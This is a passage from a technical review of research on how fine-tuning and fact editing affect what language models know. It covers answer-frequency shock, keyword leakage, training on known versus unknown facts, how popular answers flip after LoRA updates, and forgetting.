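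The first remedy averaged the fine-tuned model's score for each possible answer with the score from the untuned model, which was prompted with worked examples. This raised accuracy from 51.9% to 53.5% with low mismatch, from 43.6% to 46.9% with medium, and from 18.0% to 26.2% with high. It helped because the two models were often right about different questions. Always choosing the better model for each question would give 52.9% accuracy with medium mismatch.

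The second remedy mixed the gap-filling task from pretraining into fine-tuning, so that names still appeared about as often as in ordinary text. With 15 gap-filling examples for every factual question, accuracy rose by 0.8 points when the mismatch was low, 2 points when it was medium and 1.5 points when it was high.

Using both remedies raised average accuracy over the three datasets from 37.8% to 42.5%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. Kazemi and colleagues report this as a 12.4% improvement, which is the relative gain. Averaging the scores alone gave 42.2%, so the resource-intensive extra training added very little to averaging. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from the high-mismatch dataset, where the untuned model with worked examples did slightly better (27.0%) than the two remedies together (26.7%).

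Later work supports both ideas. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* proposes a training method that limits how far the model's output probabilities drift. This resembles averaging with the untuned model but takes effect during fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that adding generic text can even improve performance on the task being taught. In models with 150 million parameters, the best mixtures performed as well as training with up to 1.87 times as much task data. The benefit was largest when pretraining had included little or no data of that kind. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding generic text improved accuracy on a Basque question set by 2%. Kotha and Liang didn't examine which answers the models over-predicted, so their results support adding generic text but don't confirm that it works by preventing frequency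 shock.

### Improbable words that leak into other answers

Frequency shock concerns the whole mix of answers in a training set. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun (Chen Sun of Google DeepMind, not the Kai Sun who worked on Head-to-Tail), Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how a single text can affect a model. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords (three each of colours, places, jobs and foods). Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, which ranged from plain facts to fantasy and scrambled words.

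They trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. Then they gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme. After it had learned a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, for example, it also became more likely to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. They measured this leakage, which they call "priming", as the average over such prompts *x* of

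P_after(*w* | *x*) / P_before(*w* | *x*),

where *w* is the keyword and the two probabilities are the model's before and after training.

Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of leakage was the probability the model assigned to the keyword at its place in the text. Texts where this probability was below about one in a thousand caused leakage, and the rest caused very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM 2, the pattern was already visible after training on a text three times, at intervals of 20 batches. Leakage into prompts on other themes was much weaker.

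Even a common word can have a low probability in context. For example, the model gives "spaghetti" a low probability at the end of a sentence about a dish that uses kangaroo. The relationship also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword, where the word's overall frequency was constant. Because the score is a ratio, a very improbable word can score high and still almost never be the model's answer. But Sun and colleagues found cases in which the keyword displaced an answer that the model had previously been confident about.

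Researchers tested whether a keyword's improbability causes leakage by rewriting the four texts per keyword that caused the most leakage. The new versions put related words before the keyword, so "vermilion" might follow a mention of "a bright red-orange color". This "stepping-stone" method made the keyword more predictable and cut leakage by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Ordinary paraphrases of the same texts helped less, which suggests that the change in probability mattered, not just the added wording.

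Their other remedy was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes from training. Leakage fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while the models retained the new text. Sun and colleagues say they don't know why this works, or why improbable words leak in the first place. Leakage grew along with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, which only partly supports one possible explanation, that learning a surprising word takes a bigger change to the model.

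An earlier experiment suggests that improbability alone isn't enough to make a text's contents spread. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared false paragraphs with mundane and scrambled versions containing the same keywords, and the false paragraphs leaked the most. Scrambling should make a keyword at least as hard to predict as it is in the false paragraph, so the text may also have to make some sense. However, the comparison used only five false paragraphs.

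### Rare subjects and rare answers as separate causes

These results add a second way that true training examples can do harm. According to Ghosal and colleagues, training on a fact with an obscure subject makes the model attend less to names. In frequency shock, the model may attend to the name as before but put too much probability on an answer that was over-represented in fine-tuning. A training set could cause either problem without the other.

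PopQA-Controlled can't reveal frequency shock because both halves have the same three answers in the same proportions. Both fine-tuned copies should acquire any bias those proportions create on their own, so it cancels out when one copy's score is subtracted from the other's. The gap between the copies therefore doesn't measure how much harm rare answers do.

The two causes can still produce the same mistakes, since a model that makes too little use of the subject's name may also answer "actor" too often. One could check whether this happened by counting how often each copy wrongly gave one of the three training answers.

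Kazemi and colleagues varied how common the answers were without holding the subjects' popularity fixed. Their medium-mismatch training set has more rare answers than the low-mismatch one, and people born in little-known towns may well be less famous than people born in London. Some of the 8.3-point difference between the two fine-tuned models could therefore be due to the subjects' obscurity. The large share of lost answers that should have been "London" is better evidence for frequency shock, because the subjects' obscurity alone wouldn't obviously explain why so many of the losses involve that city.

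The leakage experiments suggest that leakage also depends on what the model has already learned. If a model firmly associates a person with a small town, the town's name is a probable answer to a question about that person's birthplace, however rare it is elsewhere, so training on that fact should cause little leakage. The same answer would be improbable, and more likely to leak, if the model had learned nothing about the person. Kazemi and colleagues didn't check which of the training facts T5 had already learned, so their results don't show whether rare answers are safe to train on when the model has already learned them.

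## Experiments that sort facts by what the model already knows

Popular facts may make better training examples because they are popular, or only because a model is more likely to know them already. If the second explanation is right, a developer would do better to test what the model knows than to look up page views. In an experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts by what the model already knew.

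### Four degrees of knowledge

The base model answered each question from EntityQuestions under ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples about the same relation. For each prompt, it gave one greedy answer, built by always taking the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, built by picking tokens partly at random. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and more than 15 million in all. Each question falls into one of four categories, depending on which of its answers were correct.

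| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

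About 24% of the 81,700 training facts were HighlyKnown, 25% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 34% Unknown.

A fact counts as WeaklyKnown if the model answers correctly at least once in 160 tries, which can happen by luck when the question has few plausible answers.

### Unknown facts do their damage late

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of Unknown facts but keeping the mix of relations the same. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the set), by which time the model had learned every example. They also recorded its accuracy with early stopping, which means stopping at the epoch where the model did best on separate development questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth.

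The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, removing them clearly improved accuracy, and the improvement grew with the number of Unknown examples in the set. Models trained only on the known examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and the last epoch, so long training did little damage on its own.

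A linear equation summarises the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 *K* − 8.3 *U*,

where *K* and *U* are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. Take a set that is half known and half Unknown. If the model has learned all the known examples and none of the others, the equation gives 40.6%. Once it has learned the rest, the equation gives 36.4%. The measured accuracies for such a set were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at the end. The equation therefore gets the drop right, at 4.2 points, though both of its predictions are about 2.4 points too low.

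The harm also extended to questions about seven relations absent from the training data. For these, the coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0, and accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

They tested only one model, but Becker and colleagues cite other studies that found similar effects. In some, unknown facts increased hallucination in long texts, and one traced the effect to individual claims in instruction data.

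### What the model answers instead

If Unknown examples teach a habit of guessing, they may also determine what the model guesses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that they do. A model can't easily learn a separate answer for each unfamiliar example. It can still lower its training loss by giving all of them the same "blind guess", the distribution of answers *P* that minimises

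Σᵢ L(*P*, *s*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *s*ᵢ is the answer to example *i* and L is the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best blind guess simply matches how often each answer occurs among those examples. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on this guess whenever it meets an unfamiliar question later.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two training sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four options, and the second model's approached an even split between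 B and C.

They also replaced the answers to unfamiliar TriviaQA examples with "I don't know". The resulting model declined to answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on equally many "I don't know" answers, but these weren't matched to unfamiliar questions. It declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, so the first model's pattern depended on which examples had the "I don't know" label.

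Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a set in which half the facts were Unknown. At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without relabelling, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Relabelling reduced wrong answers from 57% to 22% of all questions, but it also reduced right answers to 36.3%.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, gave similar results. Kang and colleagues scored a correct answer +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, and declined when declining scored 0. For longer texts, they trained a second model to do the scoring, using data chosen to make it score unfamiliar claims low. With this method, 64% of claims in biographies and 80%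 in plot summaries were true, compared with 47% and 45% after ordinary fine-tuning.

These experiments mostly concern questions the model couldn't have answered anyway, so many of the errors aren't fine-tuning-induced hallucinations as defined here. But the model may have partly known some of the facts classed as unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues counted an MMLU example as unfamiliar if its loss exceeded 0.36, meaning the base model gave the right option a probability below about 70%. They counted a TriviaQA example as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong. Many such facts would be MaybeKnown in the other scheme, and fine-tuning could replace a correct answer to them with a blind guess.

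For the two actors' training sets, the hypothesis predicts that a model fine-tuned on obscure people will tend to answer "actor" when given another unfamiliar name. Frequency shock predicts much the same, but Kang and colleagues add that the training answers for unfamiliar examples should matter most.

### The best-known facts are not the best examples

To test whether the facts a model knows best are the safest to train on, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned on one category at a time, with equal numbers of questions for each relation, and compared the results with those from a natural mixture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at early stopping and, in the final column, after 50 epochs.

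| Trained on | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions | WeaklyKnown questions | All, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 41.8 |

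MaybeKnown facts were the best training examples. About four fifths of their 3.1-point advantage over HighlyKnown facts came from MaybeKnown test questions. The model answered almost all HighlyKnown questions correctly after training on either set, which left little room for improvement. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs to train on facts it half knows to handle similar ones later. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeats their set-up with only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, so it can't test this conclusion.

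Training on facts from the same category as the test questions doesn't always help. At early stopping, training on WeaklyKnown facts gave lower accuracy than training on MaybeKnown facts, even on WeaklyKnown test questions. After 50 epochs, training on WeaklyKnown facts gave higher accuracy on those questions (17.2% against 12.9%), but accuracy on HighlyKnown questions had fallen to 73.5%.

The table also allows a nearly direct count of hallucinations. The base model had answered every HighlyKnown question correctly with all ten prompts. After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts, it answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, so it was now wrong on about 44% of the facts it had known best. At early stopping, it was wrong on less than 5%.

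Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar peak in the middle of their five levels of familiarity. They fine-tuned for one epoch and reported the average accuracy over the five levels of test question, which counts every level equally even though some have more questions than others. The last column below weights their Llama 3 8B results by the number of questions at each level.

| How often the base model completed the 1,920 training facts correctly | Average over levels | Weighted by number of questions |
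|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5% | 31.4% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 52.7% | 42.2% |
| 25–50% | 57.5% | 44.4% |
| 50–75% | 55.2% | 40.3% |
| Over 75% | 53.9% | 38.7% |

Moderately familiar facts made the best training examples by both measures. With the weighting, facts that the model rarely got right made better examples than the facts it knew best, whereas the published average ranked these two groups the other way round. The weighted figures are therefore more relevant to a developer whose users ask mostly about obscure things.

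The training questions were all about locations, but training on the middle level also gave the best score on 14 other topics, at 53.7%, compared with 50.3% for the facts the model knew best and 46.2% for those it never got right.

Training on unknown facts also did more harm as the amount of training grew, as it did in PaLM 2-S. Models trained on never-correct facts scored about 5 points lower than those trained on the middle level with 240 examples, and 12 points lower with 1,920. Ye and colleagues undid much of the damage without further training by restoring the original values of the 40% of weights that had changed most. This raised the accuracy of a model trained on 1,920 never-correct facts from 45.0% to 55.4%. The model could therefore keep to the question format without most of the changes, but the result doesn't show that the knowledge had survived fine-tuning, since restoring the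 original weights would bring back even erased facts.

### Whether the two findings are compatible

Ghosal and colleagues found that training on the more popular half of a question set worked better than training on the less popular half, and at least as well as training on the whole set. If popularity is a proxy for knowledge, the results for HighlyKnown facts seem to contradict one possible reading of this finding, that more popular facts are always better to train on.

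The popular half of a question set contains many facts that are not HighlyKnown. Even in the most popular of the three bands that Cheang and colleagues used, Llama 3 8B answered only 52% of questions correctly. Whether a model knows a fact also depends heavily on the relation. In the data of Gekhman and colleagues, 71% of the facts about which country something was created in were HighlyKnown, compared with 3% of those about where someone was educated. Three relations, all about countries and capitals, supplied 72% of the HighlyKnown facts.

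The answer's popularity can also affect how a fact is sorted. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) suggests that a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a better-known director. If that director happens to be the right one, repeated prompting would class the fact as known, even if the film is obscure.

The popular half is therefore more like a mixture with fewer unknown facts than usual. With early stopping, PaLM 2-S did as well when fine-tuned on the natural mixture as on MaybeKnown facts alone, and it did worst when fine-tuned on only WeaklyKnown or only Unknown facts. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that on PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on a random half of the facts worked nearly as well as training on the popular half, while training on the obscure half worked less well. On this evidence, the findings are compatible, but the slogan should be dropped.

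It is harder to settle whether knowledge explains the whole gap between the popular and obscure halves of PopQA, which is roughly 6 points. Ghosal and colleagues tuned early stopping for each training set, so their results are best compared with the early-stopping results for PaLM 2-S. In those results, a set in which half the facts were Unknown scored 43.0%, almost the same as the natural mixture, in which a third were Unknown. Only a set made up entirely of Unknown facts fell about 6 points behind. The share of unknown facts could therefore explain the PopQA gap only if almost all the facts in the obscure half were unknown. This is quite possible for a model with 7 billion parameters, since Llama 3 8B got only 5% right in the least popular band.

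The WeaklyKnown results bear more directly on the claim that weakly stored facts do harm even when they aren't new. The base model gave the right answer for each of these facts at least once, yet training on them led to scores 1.3 points lower than training on HighlyKnown facts at early stopping, and 4.6 points lower after 50 epochs. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the category probably includes some new facts. Still, the results fit a gradual effect better than a cutoff between known and unknown facts.

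The two studies seem to disagree only on MMLU. Ghosal and colleagues sorted its questions by the model's loss, which is close to sorting by knowledge, and found that the best-known questions made a better training set than the whole. In the other study, PaLM 2-S scored 3 points lower when trained on the best-known facts than when trained on the natural mixture. The format may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice question already contains the right answer, so the model has less need to practise recalling facts it half knows. The best-known part of a hard exam may also include many questions the model is far from sure about.

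### Popular but unknown, obscure but known

In these experiments, the model also knows most of the popular facts better, so a result attributed to popularity could always be due to the model's prior knowledge, and vice versa. Separating the two effects requires popular facts that the model knows poorly or unpopular facts that it knows well.

| Training facts | If only knowledge matters | If only popularity matters |
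|---|---|---|
| Popular and known | Good examples | Good examples |
| Popular but unknown | Poor examples | Good examples |
| Obscure but known | Good examples | Poor examples |
| Obscure and unknown | Poor examples | Poor examples |

Facts in both of the middle groups occur in practice. Gekhman and colleagues point out that new facts are usually about subjects that appeared in the model's pretraining data, as when the data mentioned a person but the model can't give their birthplace. Their example of a HighlyKnown fact, who founded Science of Mind, isn't widely known among people. But they didn't sort their facts by popularity, and Ghosal and colleagues didn't test which training facts Llama and Mistral could already recall.

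Gong and colleagues sorted PopQA by knowledge but didn't split the known and unknown facts by popularity, though they could have used the dataset's page views to do so. Their results still allow a rough comparison between sorting by knowledge and sorting by popularity. If popularity were only a noisy sign of knowledge, sorting by knowledge should produce a larger gap. It did on EntityQuestions, where the gap was 12 to 15 points at early stopping, compared with about 4 for sorting by popularity. On PopQA, the two methods gave nearly the same gap, about 6 points. Popularity may therefore carry some information that the division into known and unknown misses, such as how strongly the model has stored a fact. This evidence is weak because the two studies used different versions of the models and divided the questions differently.

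In another test, Gong and colleagues made known facts unknown without changing their subjects. They took questions that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 could answer and inserted the characters "$&" into the names, so popularity was the same in both training sets. The model fine-tuned on normal names scored 83.1%, and the one fine-tuned on altered names scored 44.7%. But each model was tested on the kind of names it had trained on, so the second model also faced a harder test. The second model scored 84.1% when told to remove the stray characters and reason step by step. Testing both models on normal names would have shown whether training on altered names harmed the model.

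An experiment on real facts would need to compare popular and obscure subjects within the same relation, with the same answers and equal success rates in repeated prompting. Matching only on the label "known" isn't enough, because the model may still know the popular facts in that group more reliably. Known facts about obscure subjects are scarce, but there should be enough for the experiment. A model that knows 5% of 20,000 facts about obscure subjects would provide 1,000 examples, and Ye and colleagues found clear differences between training sets of 240.

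If popularity made no difference after such matching, the result would count against popularity as a separate cause but not against the theory of Ghosal and colleagues. They use popularity as a stand-in for how strongly the model has stored a fact, and the matching would hold much of that strength constant. If popularity still made a difference, that would be harder for them to explain, unless repeated prompting misses differences in storage that matter during fine-tuning. Their simulation suggests that it can miss them, because rare facts did harm there even though the model could recall all of them.

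## Knowledge-updating experiments in which popular facts suffer more

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out what else a model gets wrong after someone updates one of its facts. They tested only facts that the model had answered correctly before they trained it, which partly controlled for what it knew. After training, the model was more likely to get one of these facts wrong if its answer was popular.

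### A graph of linked facts

They built a graph in which each entity is a node and each fact is an arrow from its subject to its answer. Starting from a few trusted facts, such as the developer of Minecraft (Mojang Studios), they had a DeepSeek model propose more facts about each new entity and kept those they could verify against Wikidata. The graph has 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities and uses 39 relations. They left out relations that can have several right answers, such as "has child", so that a changed answer would normally be wrong.

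A fact counts as popular if many arrows in the graph, called *FACTPROP*, point to its answer. According to the dataset card, 467 arrows point to the company Apple and 4 to the fruit. The card also lists 75,357 of the stored facts as inverse links, which don't count towards popularity.

This measure is only loosely related to the others. On logarithmic scales, it has a correlation of 0.41 with how often Wikipedia articles mention an entity and 0.26 with page views. For example, at least 15 arrows point to ESPN and at least 15 to Dell, but each name occurs only once in the 200,000 articles that Zhang and colleagues searched.

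They then taught models false replacements for some of these facts. For each replacement, they generated 150 question-answer pairs that expressed it in different words. To protect the model's other knowledge, they added 400 pairs about distant parts of the graph and 100 from other domains.

They trained with LoRA, whose small additional matrices *A* and *B* turn an original weight matrix *W* into

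*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*.

Here *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α sets the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues used *r* = 20 and α = 40. If *W* had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA would train 160,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The researchers added these matrices to only two parts of the attention mechanism, so the weights in the feed-forward layers did not change.

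The four models were instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (27 billion), and Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion). Two facts are linked if they share a subject or an answer. For each update, Zhang and colleagues drew up to 30 facts at each distance, from one to five links from the updated fact. They kept the facts the model already got right and asked the same questions again after training. The flip rate is the share of these answers that became wrong.

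### Which answers turned wrong

Facts with popular answers flipped more often in all four models, whether the update concerned a popular fact or a rare one.

Zhang and colleagues also report that updates to popular facts generally spread more errors, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B, with noisier results in the other models. This finding is less secure, because some of their own figures for Qwen3.5-9B contradict it. In a later experiment with ten updates of each kind, the average flip rate was 80.5% after updates to popular facts and 85.1% after updates to rare ones. The rare group's average includes a rate of 100% at one link, where rare facts have few neighbours to test. Excluding that distance, the averages are 77.9% and 81.4%. Ten updates of each kind are too few to establish that updates to rare facts spread more errors, but they make the original finding hard to rely on.

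Confusion between similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, probably does not explain most of the flipped answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the spelling of the updated entity with that of the tested one in about 139,000 pairs. When the names were at least 80% similar, 64% of answers flipped, compared with about 35% when they were less than 40% similar. But the very similar names made up less than 1% of the pairs, and nearly 89% of all flips came from the least similar ones. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, the correlation between similarity and flipping was close to zero.

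That rules out spelling as the main cause, but differences between relations could still be responsible, since popular answers are probably more common for some kinds of question, such as those about countries. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of the relation may contribute to the result.

### Anchoring a few popular facts

If popular facts are especially vulnerable, protecting them might limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues chose a small set of prompts with popular answers, called anchors, and penalised the model for changing its predictions on them:

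total loss = update loss + λ Σₓ D(*P*_before(· | *x*) ‖ *P*_after(· | *x*)).

The sum runs over the anchors *x*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. λ is 0.1.

They tested this on their graph and on two existing collections of false updates, CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF, from which they taught 100 updates at once. They compared popular anchors with random anchors, rare anchors, and questions similar in meaning to the updates. The table gives the flip rates in percent.

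| Test | No anchors | Rare | Random | Similar | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their graph, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 | 71.6 | 74.7 | – | 68.0 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 86.3 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 72.1 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 4 31B | 76.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 69.8 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Gemma 4 31B | 9.3 | 17.5 | 35.1 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Popular anchors gave the lowest flip rate in every test, and on the graph as few as five of them helped. The other results are less consistent. On the graph, rare anchors worked better than random ones, although the random ones had more popular answers. On MQuAKE-CF, random anchors were meant to keep Gemma's behaviour stable, but adding them nearly quadrupled its flip rate. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the 3.6-point advantage of popular anchors over rare ones on the graph could be partly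 chance. Their advantage across all five tests is more convincing.

### How newly learned facts survive later training

Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier evidence that models have trouble retaining obscure facts they have just learned. They cite *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, in which Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) taught models one set of facts and then trained them on something else.

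Chen and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 facts that it couldn't already recall, until it got all of them right. The facts came from PopQA, TriviaQA, or a made-up set that paired random eight-character strings. They then trained the model on a second dataset until it had learned that one almost perfectly, and tested the model on the original facts.

| Facts learned first | Still correct after training on other facts | Still correct after training on chat, code or maths |
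|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 13.5% | 38.9% |
| PopQA | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| TriviaQA | 39.8% | 57.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail data is the hardest to retain, but they base this on the random strings, which are not facts about obscure entities. The model retained PopQA facts slightly better than TriviaQA facts, although PopQA contains more obscure subjects. Mistral 7B retained the two about equally well after training on other facts (82.9% and 83.2%). This comparison is also an imperfect test of popularity, because they had removed the facts each model already knew, and the remaining TriviaQA facts may be fairly obscure too. Their results therefore show that newly learned facts are easily forgotten, but not that obscure ones are forgotten more easily.

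The type of second dataset had no consistent effect. Training on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, left only 9.4% of the TriviaQA answers correct, lower than the average after training on other facts.

Chen and colleagues explain the forgetting by comparing the directions in which two datasets push the weights. Let *g*_A and *g*_B be the gradients of the loss on the first and second datasets, and η the learning rate. One small step of training on the second dataset changes the loss on the first by about −η *g*_A·*g*_B. The loss rises, and the model starts to forget, when the two gradients point in opposing directions. However, the formula predicts the start of this forgetting poorly, because the model has just learned the first dataset almost perfectly. *g*_A is therefore close to zero, and the terms that the approximation ignores could matter more.

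Their remedy is to mix random sequences of words into the first stage and general text into the second. Llama then retained 53.2% of the random strings, 84.9% of the PopQA facts and 88.9% of the TriviaQA facts after training on other facts. For PopQA and TriviaQA, adding only the general text worked slightly better.

### What such high flip rates mean

When a model gets half or more of its previously correct answers wrong, the disturbance is more than local. In the pooled data from the spelling analysis, the flip rate was 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 38% for the smallest Qwen model, 34% for the largest and 21% for Gemma. In the later experiment, the rate for Qwen3.5-9B without anchors was 93.9% at one link and still 74.6% at five.

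Links in the graph seem to explain little of this. The facts used to test the CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF updates shared no entity with the updates, yet Qwen3.5-9B got about 90% of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues set aside 50 unrelated questions to check whether the models had deteriorated generally, but they don't report the scores alongside the flip rates.

Training without false facts can also cause such damage. Chen and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on facts it had known from the start. After training on true facts that were new to it, the model correctly answered only 24–39% of the known PopQA questions and 17–40% of the known TriviaQA questions. After training on maths word problems, the figures were 13% and 25%. Chen and colleagues deliberately trained the model for an unusually long time to cause as much forgetting as possible.

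Neither set of experiments shows that the missing facts were erased. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model whose recall of old facts collapsed when it trained on new ones, then recovered as it kept training on the same new facts. The model was not trained on the old facts again, so it must have retained them through the collapse. A slower and more lasting decline followed. In a pretrained language model, the recovery happened only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers. A flip rate measured only once could therefore include many facts that the model has only temporarily stopped producing.

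In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models that had learned a replacement answer sometimes accepted both the old and the new answer when asked to verify them, which is another reason for caution. That result concerns the updated fact itself, but researchers could use the same test on the facts around it. Many of the flipped facts may well have survived in the updated Qwen and Gemma models, since LoRA left the feed-forward layers untouched, where earlier research locates much factual knowledge.

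Heavy damage also makes differences between popular and rare facts harder to interpret. If a model has largely stopped using stored information about individual subjects, its remaining correct answers may depend mostly on which answers it now tends to give. But facts with popular answers flipped more often even in Gemma, where about four fifths of all answers survived, so a general collapse can't fully explain the difference.

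### Lucky guesses among the correct answers

The model may have got some answers right before the update by guessing from a name. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) gives the example of guessing a Spanish-speaking birthplace for someone called Federico López. Such guesses should be right more often when the answer is popular. A model that outputs "United States" whenever it is unsure will sometimes be right, but it will almost never guess a small village correctly.

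The facts with popular answers therefore probably included more lucky guesses. Suppose stored facts flip at a rate *f*_s, guesses flip at a higher rate *f*_g, and guesses make up a share *g* of the correct answers. The overall flip rate is then

*f*_s + *g*(*f*_g − *f*_s).

In a hypothetical case where stored facts flipped 30% of the time and guesses 80% of the time, a group of popular answers with 20% guesses would have a flip rate of 40%, and a group of less popular answers with no guesses would have a rate of 30%. Popular answers would look more fragile even though the stored facts in both groups were equally likely to flip. Nobody has measured how many of the correct answers were guesses.

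Repeated prompting would remove some guesses but not all, because a model can make the same guess from a name every time. A better filter would exclude questions whose answers can be guessed from a name. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* uses an existing set of questions filtered this way.

A small experiment in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) avoids the problem because a model could hardly guess its answers, which are the identifier codes of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. After fine-tuning on other terms, the model got 24 of 43 previously known codes wrong. The popularity of the terms in a text corpus didn't significantly predict which codes it got wrong, but with only 43 facts, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

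### Why the findings point in opposite directions

Ghosal and colleagues found that the gap between their two copies widened on obscure test questions, and concluded that weakly stored facts go wrong first. Their experiments differ from those of Zhang and colleagues in almost every way that could matter.

| | Ghosal and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts taught | True | False replacements, mixed with unrelated questions |
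| Measure of popularity | Page views of the subject | Number of facts with the same answer |
| Facts tested | All test questions | Only those the model answered correctly before training |
| Links to the facts taught | Not part of the design | One to five links in the main experiments |
| Comparison | Two fine-tuned copies | One model before and after training |

Testing only facts that a model already answers correctly can't produce the conflict on its own. If a model knows a share *k* of the facts in a group and a share *f* of those turn wrong, it loses *k* × *f* of all the facts in the group. Models know more of the popular facts, so if those also turned wrong more often, removing the filter would make the losses on popular facts look even larger relative to those on rare facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) shows why the filter is useful. When models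 continued pretraining on new documents, their knowledge of frequently mentioned entities improved briefly and then deteriorated, while they barely learned facts about rare entities and so had little to forget.

The more important difference is that Ghosal and colleagues subtracted the accuracy of one fine-tuned copy from that of another, so any equal loss in both would cancel out. The small gap they found on famous subjects shows that the choice of training facts made little difference there, but it doesn't show how many facts about those subjects either copy had lost.

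Facts with popular answers flip more often, and the most likely reason this finding conflicts with the other study is that the two groups measured the popularity of different entities. This is an inference, since neither group measured the popularity of both subjects and answers. If 467 facts have Apple as their answer, most of their subjects can't be nearly as famous as Apple. A very famous subject may also have a rare answer, as Minecraft does with Mojang Studios. The facts with popular answers could therefore have had more obscure subjects on average. If so, both studies may have found that facts about obscure subjects are fragile. Zhang and colleagues could test this by sorting the same flips by the subject's page views.

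Two other results suggest that popular facts aren't fragile in general. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others, and then tried to make the models forget particular facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both the frequent and the rare biographies. But when the model had to complete a biography, it retained about 20 points more accuracy for the people it had seen more often. OLMo 7B, an open model with public pretraining text, also forgot rarely mentioned capitals faster than frequently mentioned ones. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often the subject and the answer appeared near each other, which is closer to the frequency of the fact than a count of arrows. They were also trying to remove the facts they tested,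 so their results don't directly measure accidental damage.

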